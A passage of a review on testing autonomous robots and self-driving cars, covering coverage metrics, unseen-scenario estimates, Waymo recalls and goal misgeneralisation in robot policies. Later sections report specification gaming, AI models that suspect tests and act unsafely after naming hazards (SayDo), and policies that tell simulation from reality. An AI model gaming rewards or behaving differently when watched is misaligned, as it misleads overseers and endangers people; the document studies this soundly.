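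All the methods agreed that the robots broke the red-zone rule. The agreement between the formal models and the simulators is weak evidence, because the models were built from the simulators' output. The real trials are better evidence, since the paper describes no tuning to match them. But the robots wandered at random and had no instruction to avoid the exit, so it would have been surprising if they had stayed away. The times are more revealing:

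| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simulation correctly showed that the design needed changing, but its estimate of how long robots would crowd the exit was wrong by a factor of four. There were only five real runs, and the cameras sometimes lost track of a robot underneath a carrier, once for almost 23 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues thought the gap between simulation and experiment might shrink with many more trials, but considered them too expensive.

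Other projects also combine some of these methods. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes formally verified safety controllers for factory robots, which were then tested in a digital twin, a detailed simulated copy of the workplace. Lestingi (2024), in *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, includes human fatigue in formal models of healthcare robots. A learning program then uses data recorded in the field to update the model of human behaviour, and the analysis is repeated. This should make the modelled people more realistic than the always-attentive person in the BERT 2 study, but each updated model still needs new observations to confirm it.

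Engineers can also adjust the requirement until the robot passes. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* describes a robot arm for catching dead rocket stages, which researchers checked by proof, in simulation and on a physical testbed. The arm failed two requirements on hardware that it had met in simulation. One was to grip with 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. The other was to pull the target back further than the arm's safety mode allowed. The researchers accepted any grip between 100 and 180 newtons and lowered the minimum pulling distance by a third, and the arm then passed.

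*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a later review, cites the study as an example of hardware limits that simulation had not revealed. Changing the requirements may have been right, since a grip of 180 newtons is unnecessary if 100 will hold the target. But the new limits were based on what the real hardware did, so meeting them on the same testbed is weak evidence that they are adequate. In a separate test, the researchers reduced the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out and the monitors detected the fault, so 40 newtons is too little, but the test does not show whether 100 is enough.

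## Finding what the tests left out

None of the BERT 2 handovers included a person who wasn't ready, yet the rule for that case scored perfectly in both the proof and the simulation. Engineers look for such gaps by measuring coverage, the share of items on a list that their tests have exercised, so the meaning of a high score depends on what the list includes.

### What coverage measures count

| List | What counts as covered | A gap that full coverage could leave |
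|---|---|---|
| Code | A line or branch that ran | The stopping code ran, but never with a missing laser reading |
| Requirements | A requirement whose triggering condition occurred | No requirement mentions cables on the floor |
| Situations | A listed situation that occurred in a test | The list has "person crossing", but every simulated person was a healthy adult |
| Combinations | A pair or larger group of conditions that occurred together | The robot met wet floors at glass doors, but never in a crowd |
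| Operating domain | A part of the approved places and conditions that the tests reached | The tests reached every corridor, but not during a fire drill |

Code coverage comes from ordinary software testing. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes reached at each "if". *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions both, along with finer measures for individual conditions. These measures help with hand-written controllers, but a neural network does much the same calculations for every input, so one uneventful run can execute nearly all of its code.

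Measuring coverage of situations or of the operating domain requires dividing a continuous world into discrete categories. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can enumerate every driving situation. Engineers therefore group situations, but broad groups make high coverage scores easy to reach. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out that categories as generic as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" can already give a score of 100%.

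Dividing scenarios into finer classes lowers the coverage score quickly, because n yes-or-no features make 2ⁿ classes. In an example from *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), three features make eight classes and the recorded drives contain one of them, so coverage is 12.5%. With 20 features, one class would be about a millionth of the total.

Developers of self-driving cars often report simulated miles instead of coverage. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that mileage is no substitute, because it doesn't show whether the roads, traffic and weather varied. Counting how many times the simulation visited each situation is more useful. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) includes this count in its account of situation coverage. The count helps because flaky tests, whose results can change between runs,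 need to be run several times.

### Testing every pair

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests than running all 9,765,625 combinations of ten factors with five values each. There are 45 ways to choose two factors, each with 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs in all. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each choice of two factors. At least 25 tests are therefore needed, and a program that picks the tests well can cover all 1,125 pairs in a few dozen.

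A smaller case shows how this works. Three factors with two values each make eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Floor | Door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Wood | Empty |
| 2 | Dry | Glass | Crowded |
| 3 | Wet | Wood | Crowded |
| 4 | Wet | Glass | Empty |

If the robot fails whenever a wet floor and a glass door occur together, test 4 exposes the fault. But if the corridor must also be crowded for it to fail, all four tests pass. With ten factors, 40 tests can include at most 40 of the 125 combinations of values for any three factors, so at least 68% of the three-way combinations go untested. Covering them all would take at least 125 tests.

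Covering pairs of factor values is still a sensible minimum. *WM-Cov* (2026), which measures coverage for driving simulators that generate their own scenes, includes pairs because failures often come from an interaction between the context and a vehicle's behaviour. It combines single-factor and pairwise coverage into one score, which can hide low pairwise coverage. If both parts have equal weight, a score of 60% could mean 60% on each, or 100% single-factor coverage and only 20% pairwise coverage.

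Like grids, pairwise tests miss failures between the chosen values. They also miss failures that depend on the order of events. One fault can hide another. If the robot hits the glass door in test 4 before it reaches the wet patch, that test provides no evidence about its braking. Some pairs can't occur, such as overtaking on a single-lane road, so engineers have to remove them before computing the score.

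### Estimating how much is still unseen

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes a requirement that developers show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. A coverage score can't show this because it only covers scenarios that have already been listed. A statistical rule can give a partial answer.

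The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a type nobody has met before:

P(new type) ≈ f₁/n

The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about f₁/n, where n is the number of encounters so far and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a hospital robot has logged 2,000 encounters and 40 types appear only once, that chance is about 40/2,000, or 2%.

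We can see why by treating any encounter in the log as if it came last. It would have been new only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 2,000 encounters. Types that have occurred hundreds of times don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

*STADS* (2018) applied the same rule to software testing, treating each test input as an animal that an ecologist catches and each kind of program behaviour as a species. Dividing 1 by the estimate gives the number of further tests to expect before the next discovery. For the hospital robot this is 1/0.02 = 50 encounters, so a robot that makes 50 trips a day, with one notable encounter per trip, would meet something new about once a day.

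Chance error alone means the true figure could be between roughly 1% and 3%. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the next new type will be, which might be a bunch of balloons or a toddler lying on the floor.

### When the types or the conditions change

The rule assumes that encounters are independent draws from stable conditions. A new wing, a change of season or a new model of trolley breaks that assumption, and so do events that come in bursts. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup within minutes of each other because they had wrongly predicted how it would move. This rare type would appear twice in a log, so it would add nothing to f₁ and the estimate would be too low. Counting each event once, however many robots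 met it, avoids this error.

The rule also assumes that everyone agrees on the types. If every person in a corridor counts as the same type, the hospital robot's log may contain no singletons, which would make the estimate zero. If the types distinguish age, clothing, walking aid and lighting, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. Classifying about 1,500 short recordings by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised that to 78, and the share of data in thinly sampled types rose too. With the finest classification, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. However, a policy may handle many of those types equally well. The most useful division separates encounters only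 where the robot should respond differently, and engineers should settle it before they look at the log.

Another approach is to estimate how many encounters a complete list would need. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, sort recorded motorway traffic into categories with a neural network, then add an imaginary category with a small probability that the engineer chooses. They compute how much data is needed to be confident of seeing every category, including the imaginary one. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 encounters to be 95% confident of seeing just that category. The result does not cover categories rarer than the one the engineer imagined.

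### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who warned about weekly updates, has made the heavy-tail argument that rare types of surprise may be so numerous that repairing the known ones barely reduces the total. In an imaginary example, two robots each meet a surprise they can't handle once in 10,000 trips, and their developers repair every type they see in each robot's first million trips.

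| | Robot with few types of surprise | Robot with many |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once in 100,000 trips | Once in 100 million trips |
| Surprises in a million trips | About 100 | About 100 |
| Types seen and repaired | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises that remain | Almost none | 99% |

Both teams did the same amount of testing and repaired everything they found, but one of them has hardly improved its robot. A team can tell from its logs which situation it is in. If the same surprises keep coming back, the list of possible surprises is probably short. If nearly every surprise is the first of its kind, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of meeting a new one stays high, and repairing cases individually won't help much.

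One reply is that a good repair handles more than the case that prompted it. A robot that learns to stop for any solid object in its path doesn't need separate repairs for a dropped tray and a sleeping dog. If each repair also removed 1% of the remaining types of failure, 100 repairs would remove about 63% of them instead of 1%. Developers could measure how far real repairs generalise by testing each one on related cases they kept back.

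Another reply is that the total harm matters more than the number of types of surprise. If one surprise in ten injures someone, the robot with 10,000 types injures someone once in 100,000 trips, which may be acceptable without any repairs. People also meet situations they have never seen, and Waymo's injury record shows that a fleet can do better than average drivers without a complete list of them. I find this persuasive for ordinary injuries, but much less so for deaths, where a few unrepaired types could account for most of the total.

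### Can more simulation reveal a missing factor?

There is a more basic limit on simulation, which follows from two premises:

1. Coverage is always relative to a list of factors.
2. A simulator contains only the factors that someone thought to put in it.

Running more simulations can't reveal a factor missing from the simulator. If no simulated door is made of glass, no number of runs will include one, but coverage can still reach 100%.

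The first premise is true by definition. The second is slightly too strong, because a simulation can expose problems that nobody listed. The software crash in the BERT 2 simulation, for example, came from the timing of the robot's own programs. Searches can also find surprising combinations of familiar factors. But these effects all come from things already in the simulator.

Scenarios from real logs can add factors that engineers overlooked. But a catalogue built from logs is only as complete as the recordings, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out, and *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) adds that a database can't contain an unforeseen event before it happens. Some programs describe recorded scenes with a fixed set of tags, and Roßberg and colleagues note that this method can't detect scenarios the tags don't cover.

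Learned video simulators weaken the second premise further, because engineers don't choose the simulators' factors one by one. A network trained on enough recordings might produce a mirrored wardrobe on a trolley even if no engineer had thought of one. Its output still depends on what was in the recordings, and may include events that can't happen. *WM-Cov* therefore makes validity one of its categories, so that engineers can separate admissible test evidence from the rest.

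Language models can propose cases from a much wider range of human experience than one team has. A model might suggest a patient in a Halloween costume or a helium balloon at the height of the robot's laser. Developers still have to build each case in a simulator that can represent it. Suggesting a polished floor is no use if the simulator gives every floor the same friction. The suggestions also come without reliable estimates of how often each case occurs. Developers could measure how useful the suggestions are by asking a model for a list of hazards, then checking how many later incidents were on it.

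More runs of the same simulator cannot reveal factors it leaves out. New sources of information can add some of those factors, but cannot show that the list of factors is complete. Real-world operation keeps producing surprises because it includes every factor at its natural frequency. In *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (2026), Vibhor Sood of the robot maker Burro gives sensor interference and changing greenhouses as examples of conditions that no simulation predicted.

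### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

One of the best-documented recent gaps involved a factor the developer already knew about. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. One of its engineering directors said at the launch that construction and police activity could be different there, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, but Waymo's cars still drove into closed lanes.

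The account of the spring events comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describe the autumn events.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
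| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June | Waymo updated the software on 3,871 cars and began to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrowed its operating domain to reduce exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three cars drove through lanes that road crews had closed with cones |
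| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars |

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and the next day another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. In response, California called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard", as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, and by 30 November it still had no permanent fix for how its cars handled closed lanes.

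Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these closures, so the gap didn't show in its injury statistics, even after more than 270 million driverless miles. A hospital that counts only injuries could likewise miss a robot that regularly drives through taped-off areas, so it also needs separate counts of near misses and broken rules.

The heavy tail doesn't explain the failures well either, because construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, as TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* points out. More likely, "construction zone" is too broad a type. Cones, ramp signs and a line of slow police cars look quite different, so success with some closures may not carry over to others.

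Waymo attributed the spring incidents to some cars failing to recognise the zone and some giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause suggests a fault that appears only when a closure and another hazard occur together, so separate tests of each could have missed it.

The public figures don't show whether the June repair helped. There were 13 reported events in April and May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, but Waymo hasn't said how many closures its cars handled correctly in either period. A similar problem arose with school buses, where most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

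In the other November recall, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car had a collision. This is a different kind of gap, because a test list could include both "officer directing traffic" and "officer hidden" without any test in which the second followed the first. Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

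### Keeping the robot where it was tested

Developers can respond to a gap by narrowing the operating domain, which removes the risk even if nobody fully understands the fault. This works best if the boundary is easy to check. A hospital robot can reliably stay on two storeys or stop work at 8 p.m. A "dry floors only" rule is harder to follow, because the robot or someone on staff has to notice the water.

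Waymo narrowed its domain on 6 November to avoid freeway closures, but three cars entered a closure three days later. Removing freeways altogether is a much clearer boundary. Waymo had similar trouble with floods. NHTSA records that by 20 April it had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as an interim remedy. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

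### Detecting the unfamiliar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how far each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Pal and colleagues list several common scores, including the network's confidence in its top answer and the distance between the network's internal representations of the new input and earlier ones. The runtime monitors described earlier compare the robot's motion with a model, whereas these detectors flag strange inputs even if the motion is normal.

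The detector needs a measured miss rate as well as a false-alarm rate. Suppose 2% of encounters are unfamiliar, and the detector misses 10% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. In 1,000 encounters, it catches 18 of the 20 unfamiliar ones and raises 49 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false, so staff may start to ignore them. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses.

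It is hard to measure how often a detector misses things nobody has seen before, because engineers have no examples to test it with. They can instead leave some known types of object, such as wheelchairs, out of the training data and see whether the detector detects them. The number of types matters more than the number of images, since 10,000 pictures of wheelchairs still cover only one type. If the detector catches all 59 of 59 types chosen at random, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of types like those. Objects that nobody anticipated may be harder to detect. Pal and colleagues warn that many benchmarks use specially collected outliers, which don't represent rare but valid conditions that the training data barely includes.

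Some hazards look familiar to the robot, such as a glass door that its laser registers as open space. In other cases, the robot detects the hazard but responds badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road.

### When stopping is dangerous

The usual response to an alarm is to stop and call a person. Stopping is often right at low speed in an empty corridor, but on a freeway a stationary car is an obstacle to everything behind it. Baron reports that Waymo's cars have blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and CBS News describes cars shutting down there during a power cut. An event like a power cut can stop many robots at once, when emergency crews need the roads.

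Moving away after a collision can be more dangerous than stopping. In 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had already hit, then dragged the person along the road, according to CNN. A rule to clear the road after every collision would be as dangerous in that situation as a rule to stop would be when an ambulance needs to pass.

A stop therefore needs its own requirements and tests. A hospital robot might be required not to stop in a lift doorway, across a fire door or in front of a resuscitation team, and never to move while someone is touching it. Engineers could trigger the alarm at random points on real routes, cut the network connection in some trials, and record how often the stopped robot blocks a bed and how long a person takes to move the robot.

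## Telling the intended goal from another that passes the same tests

Tests show only what a robot did, and different goals can lead to the same actions. Suppose a hospital robot has to put used cups in the red bin, and the red bin has stood by the door in every test. A robot that learned "go to the red bin" and one that learned "go to the bin by the door" will both pass every time, and will behave differently only when a cleaner moves the bins.

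Many different rules can pass the same tests, even when the tests are varied. Suppose ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 scenarios, and the robot has to choose between two bins in each. A robot that chose correctly in 40 scenarios could be following any of 2⁹⁸⁴ rules in the other 984. Most of those rules are absurd, so testers need to look for the few that a robot might plausibly have learned.

### Gaming, misgeneralisation and incompetence

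Specification gaming means satisfying a reward or requirement as written while defeating its purpose, which can happen whenever the wording doesn't fully capture the intention. If a training program gives a point whenever the gripper opens over a bin, the robot might learn to keep opening and closing an empty gripper there.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a robot keeps a skill in new conditions but uses it to pursue a different goal. For example, the robot may carry the cup smoothly to the wrong bin, the blue one, because that bin is now by the door. Dropping the cup or getting stuck on the way would instead show a lack of skill.

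To tell these failures apart, engineers can score the failed run with the original reward. A robot that gamed the reward still scores highly. The other two kinds of failure score badly, and the question is then whether the robot's actions make sense as the pursuit of something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this question into a comparison of two probabilities for a run τ:

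p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible ways of acting d, which need not serve any goal

Here η is how likely each goal or way of acting seemed beforehand. If the reward is low but p_agent is higher on average, the policy has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, one policy went to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for another policy, which had memorised a route and got lost when it started from a new square. The calculation is impractical for a real robot, which could have far too many goals.

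The repairs differ as well. Gaming calls for a better reward, misgeneralisation for more varied training, and incompetence often just for more practice.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally, mostly in simple video games. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct and the agent could still dodge enemies, but it had learned the wrong goal.

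"Run to the right" explains this behaviour, but so does "run to the wall". To distinguish the two, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so "run to the right" is the better description.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

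A little variety in training can help a lot. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But an agent that had to find cheese in the corner of a maze kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area. Developers therefore can't assume that a fixed amount of variety is enough for every task.

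### Robots that pick up the usual object

Most of the evidence on robot policies comes from the simulated benchmark LIBERO. In a typical task, an arm must pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. When they moved objects further, success rates above 90% fell sharply, often to zero. The arm tended to reach for the object's old position. It also grasped at empty air when the bottle was missing, and made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

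Some of these policies may have memorised a movement, which is closer to incompetence than to a wrong goal. Testers have to give a policy a choice between goals to find out whether it has the wrong one.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies while varying seven factors, one at a time. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, normally succeeded in 97.1% of runs. Its success rate fell to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose, but only to 81.5% when the researchers reworded the instruction. Rewording doesn't change the correct action, so a policy can pass that test while ignoring the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks when the researchers deleted the instruction, and it almost always failed when they asked for a different object in the same scene.

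Scores on this benchmark have since improved. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that succeeds in 69.7% of runs with a moved camera and 66.0% with a changed starting pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports another policy that scored 80% across all seven kinds of change without extra training. It scored 84% on reworded instructions but, for the same reason as before, this doesn't show that it follows them.

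Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, made 50 new tasks by keeping LIBERO's layouts and changing what the robot had to do. They recorded how often each policy did the new task and how often it did the one it had learned for that scene:

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Standard LIBERO, no instruction | New tasks: did the new task | New tasks: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
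| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The policies can use language when a task requires it. In one group of LIBERO tasks, all ten share the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Without an instruction, the three policies succeeded in 3% to 10% of those runs, no better than a robot that always does the same task. In the other groups, the scene usually shows which task is intended, so the policies could learn the tasks in training with little use of the instructions.

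Some of the failures on new tasks probably occurred because the policies lacked the necessary skill. In one group of these tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the policies had learned to pick up. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the old object had been attracting the arm, but the policies still failed most of the time without it.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tried the same kind of test on real robots. They left the scene alone and asked for another object that the robot could see and reach:

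| Policy | Simulation: took the named object | Simulation: took the usual object | Real robot: took the named object | Real robot: took the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The fault carried over from simulation to hardware almost unchanged. The robots skilfully picked up something nobody had asked for, so the problem wasn't incompetence. Two other policies, which also learn to predict how a scene will change, did no better in simulation.

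Jiang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the two policies in the table. A simple classifier could identify the name of the requested object from this activity almost perfectly. The information was therefore present, but it rarely determined which object the arm went for. After training on these scenes, the internal activity depended more on the scene and less on the requested object. The researchers don't claim that this shift caused the failures.

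As in CoinRun, a few varied examples helped. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of each main task. Adding two demonstrations of each of four neglected tasks raised its success on them from 3 of 40 runs to 22 of 40. The researchers could also strengthen the effect of the instruction while the robot was running:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the action the policy chooses with the instruction, a₀ is the action from a version that sees only the scene, and ω is 1.5. Together with the extra demonstrations, this raised success to 30 of 40.

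### A procedure for separating goals

A developer can look for a wrong goal before the robot enters service:

1. List the cues that have accompanied every pass so far, and the goal that each one suggests.
2. For each pair of goals, find a scenario in which they call for different actions.
3. Change one cue at a time.
4. Change the instruction while holding the scene fixed.
5. Record where the robot goes, as well as whether it passes.
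6. Repeat the informative scenarios on the real robot.

In the bin example, suppose the robot has always started from its charger, the red bin has always been by the door, and the instruction has always been to use the red bin. At least four goals or habits would then explain a perfect record. The table shows which bin the robot would go to under each one.

| What the robot may have learned | Tests so far | Swap the bins | Ask for the blue bin | Start somewhere else |
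|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the bin named in the instruction | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Go to the red bin, whatever anyone says | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Go to the bin by the door | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| Repeat the usual turns and distances | Red | Blue | Red | Neither |

Each row has a different pattern, so three new scenarios are enough to separate all four. Changing two cues at once could hide the fault. If the developer swaps the bins and also asks for the blue one, the first and third robots both go to the blue bin by the door, so the faulty robot passes.

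Each scenario needs several runs, because a policy may follow one cue on some runs and another on the rest. If the robot goes to the red bin in all ten runs after the swap, it could still choose the other bin in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. If the robot never reaches the blue bin when asked, the developer can remove the red one and ask again. A robot that still fails probably lacks the skill or can't recognise the bin.

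The reverse of step 4 is also useful. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes tests that hold the instruction fixed and remove or contradict the camera image. They use short commands, such as moving an object to the left, which make it easy to measure whether the arm moves in the correct direction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes between following instructions about what to do and about how to do it. A robot might take the cup to the correct bin every time and still ignore a request to carry it upright.

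The procedure can rule out only the goals that somebody listed. If the red bin is also the taller one, none of the four scenarios can show whether the robot responds to colour or height. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to favour cues that are easier to learn or that give more frequent rewards. The list should therefore start with position, colour and any intermediate step that always comes before success.

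### Cues that exist only in the simulator

Simulation adds cues that a developer might never think to list. For example, the simulator might draw no shadows, or always place the bins exactly parallel to the wall. Every simulated test contains the same cue, so the policy can rely on it and still pass, as the robots that slid along simulated walls did.

A policy can also learn to distinguish the simulator from the real world. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) examined policies trained on both real and simulated demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block. A classifier could identify whether a policy was in simulation or reality from the policy's internal activity, with 100% accuracy at the input stage and 74% to 93% at the final stage. In each setting, the policies also acted more like the demonstrations from that setting.

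The cause was benign, because the two worlds had different physics and so required different pushes. In a further experiment with two simulators, removing the visual differences reduced success when the physics differed and increased it when the physics matched. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* that policies for three other tasks also kept the two worlds almost perfectly distinguishable.

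If training has taught a policy to recognise the simulator and behave differently elsewhere, a pass in simulation doesn't show how it will behave on the real robot. Making the simulated images more realistic may not solve this, and could make the policy worse if the physics is still wrong. The developer needs to match the simulator's physics to the real world and run paired trials on the real robot.

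### Behaving differently during a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of machines designed to recognise a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars could detect an official emissions test from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

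No study described here has found a physical robot hiding unsafe behaviour from its testers. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. It gave six advanced AI models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as a candle under a curtain. The models either answered questions about a robot or controlled a simulated arm. They often suspected a test in early versions of the scenes, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs before each hazard.

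In the final version, where the models' reasoning was visible, it showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step control episodes. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion and 39% of the others, but suspicion had no systematic effect across the models. That model's difference may also have another explanation, since an obvious hazard could both arouse suspicion and be easier to avoid.

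The form of the test had a much larger effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the unsafe action in 2% of episodes when it answered questions in a chat and in 80% when it controlled the arm. Closed models showed no measurable increase. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so a developer who checked only whether it recognised hazards would have been misled.

Developers can check a robot for test-dependent behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing only the signs of a test, such as extra cameras, tape on the floor or a watching engineer. They can also compare test results with independent recordings from ordinary working days, much as the West Virginia researchers compared cars' emissions on the road with the official results.

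### Whether the goal matters if the behaviour is right

Some engineers would say that only behaviour within the operating domain matters. If the hospital bolts the red bin to the floor by the door, a robot that goes to whichever bin is by the door does its job. A shield or a speed limit also protects people regardless of which goal the robot has learned. Kim and colleagues take a related position in their survey, counting alignment as evidence of safety only when it is explicitly tied to reducing hazards.

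Goals can also be hard to identify because an inspector who relies on a system's internal signals can predict the wrong behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent ran to the right, but the part of the system that estimated future reward gave the highest value to standing next to the wall. Jiang and colleagues could identify the correct object from signals inside policies that then picked up the wrong one.

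The opposing view is that goals predict behaviour outside the tests. Langosco and colleagues' "run to the right" hypothesis correctly predicted what the agent would do at a wall it could pass through, a kind it had never met. Similarly, anyone who knew that GR00T N1.7 goes for the usual object could have predicted most of its failures on the real robot. Someone who knew only that it had passed its earlier tests would have expected it to succeed.

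A capable robot with the wrong goal may also do more harm than an incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence risks only accidents, while an agent that skilfully pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. For example, a robot that reliably delivers clinical waste to whatever now stands by the door could leave a bag of it in the laundry, whereas a robot that gets stuck with the bag is only a nuisance.

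Ignoring a robot's goal is reasonable where the operating domain guarantees that all the plausible goals lead to the same behaviour, and somebody can check that the guarantee still holds. A bin bolted in place meets both conditions. Most of a hospital doesn't, because people move things and give new instructions. A robot that takes spoken orders is useful because the same room can call for different actions. Tests that distinguish between its plausible goals are therefore tests of ordinary behaviour within its domain, and they are needed even if only that behaviour matters.
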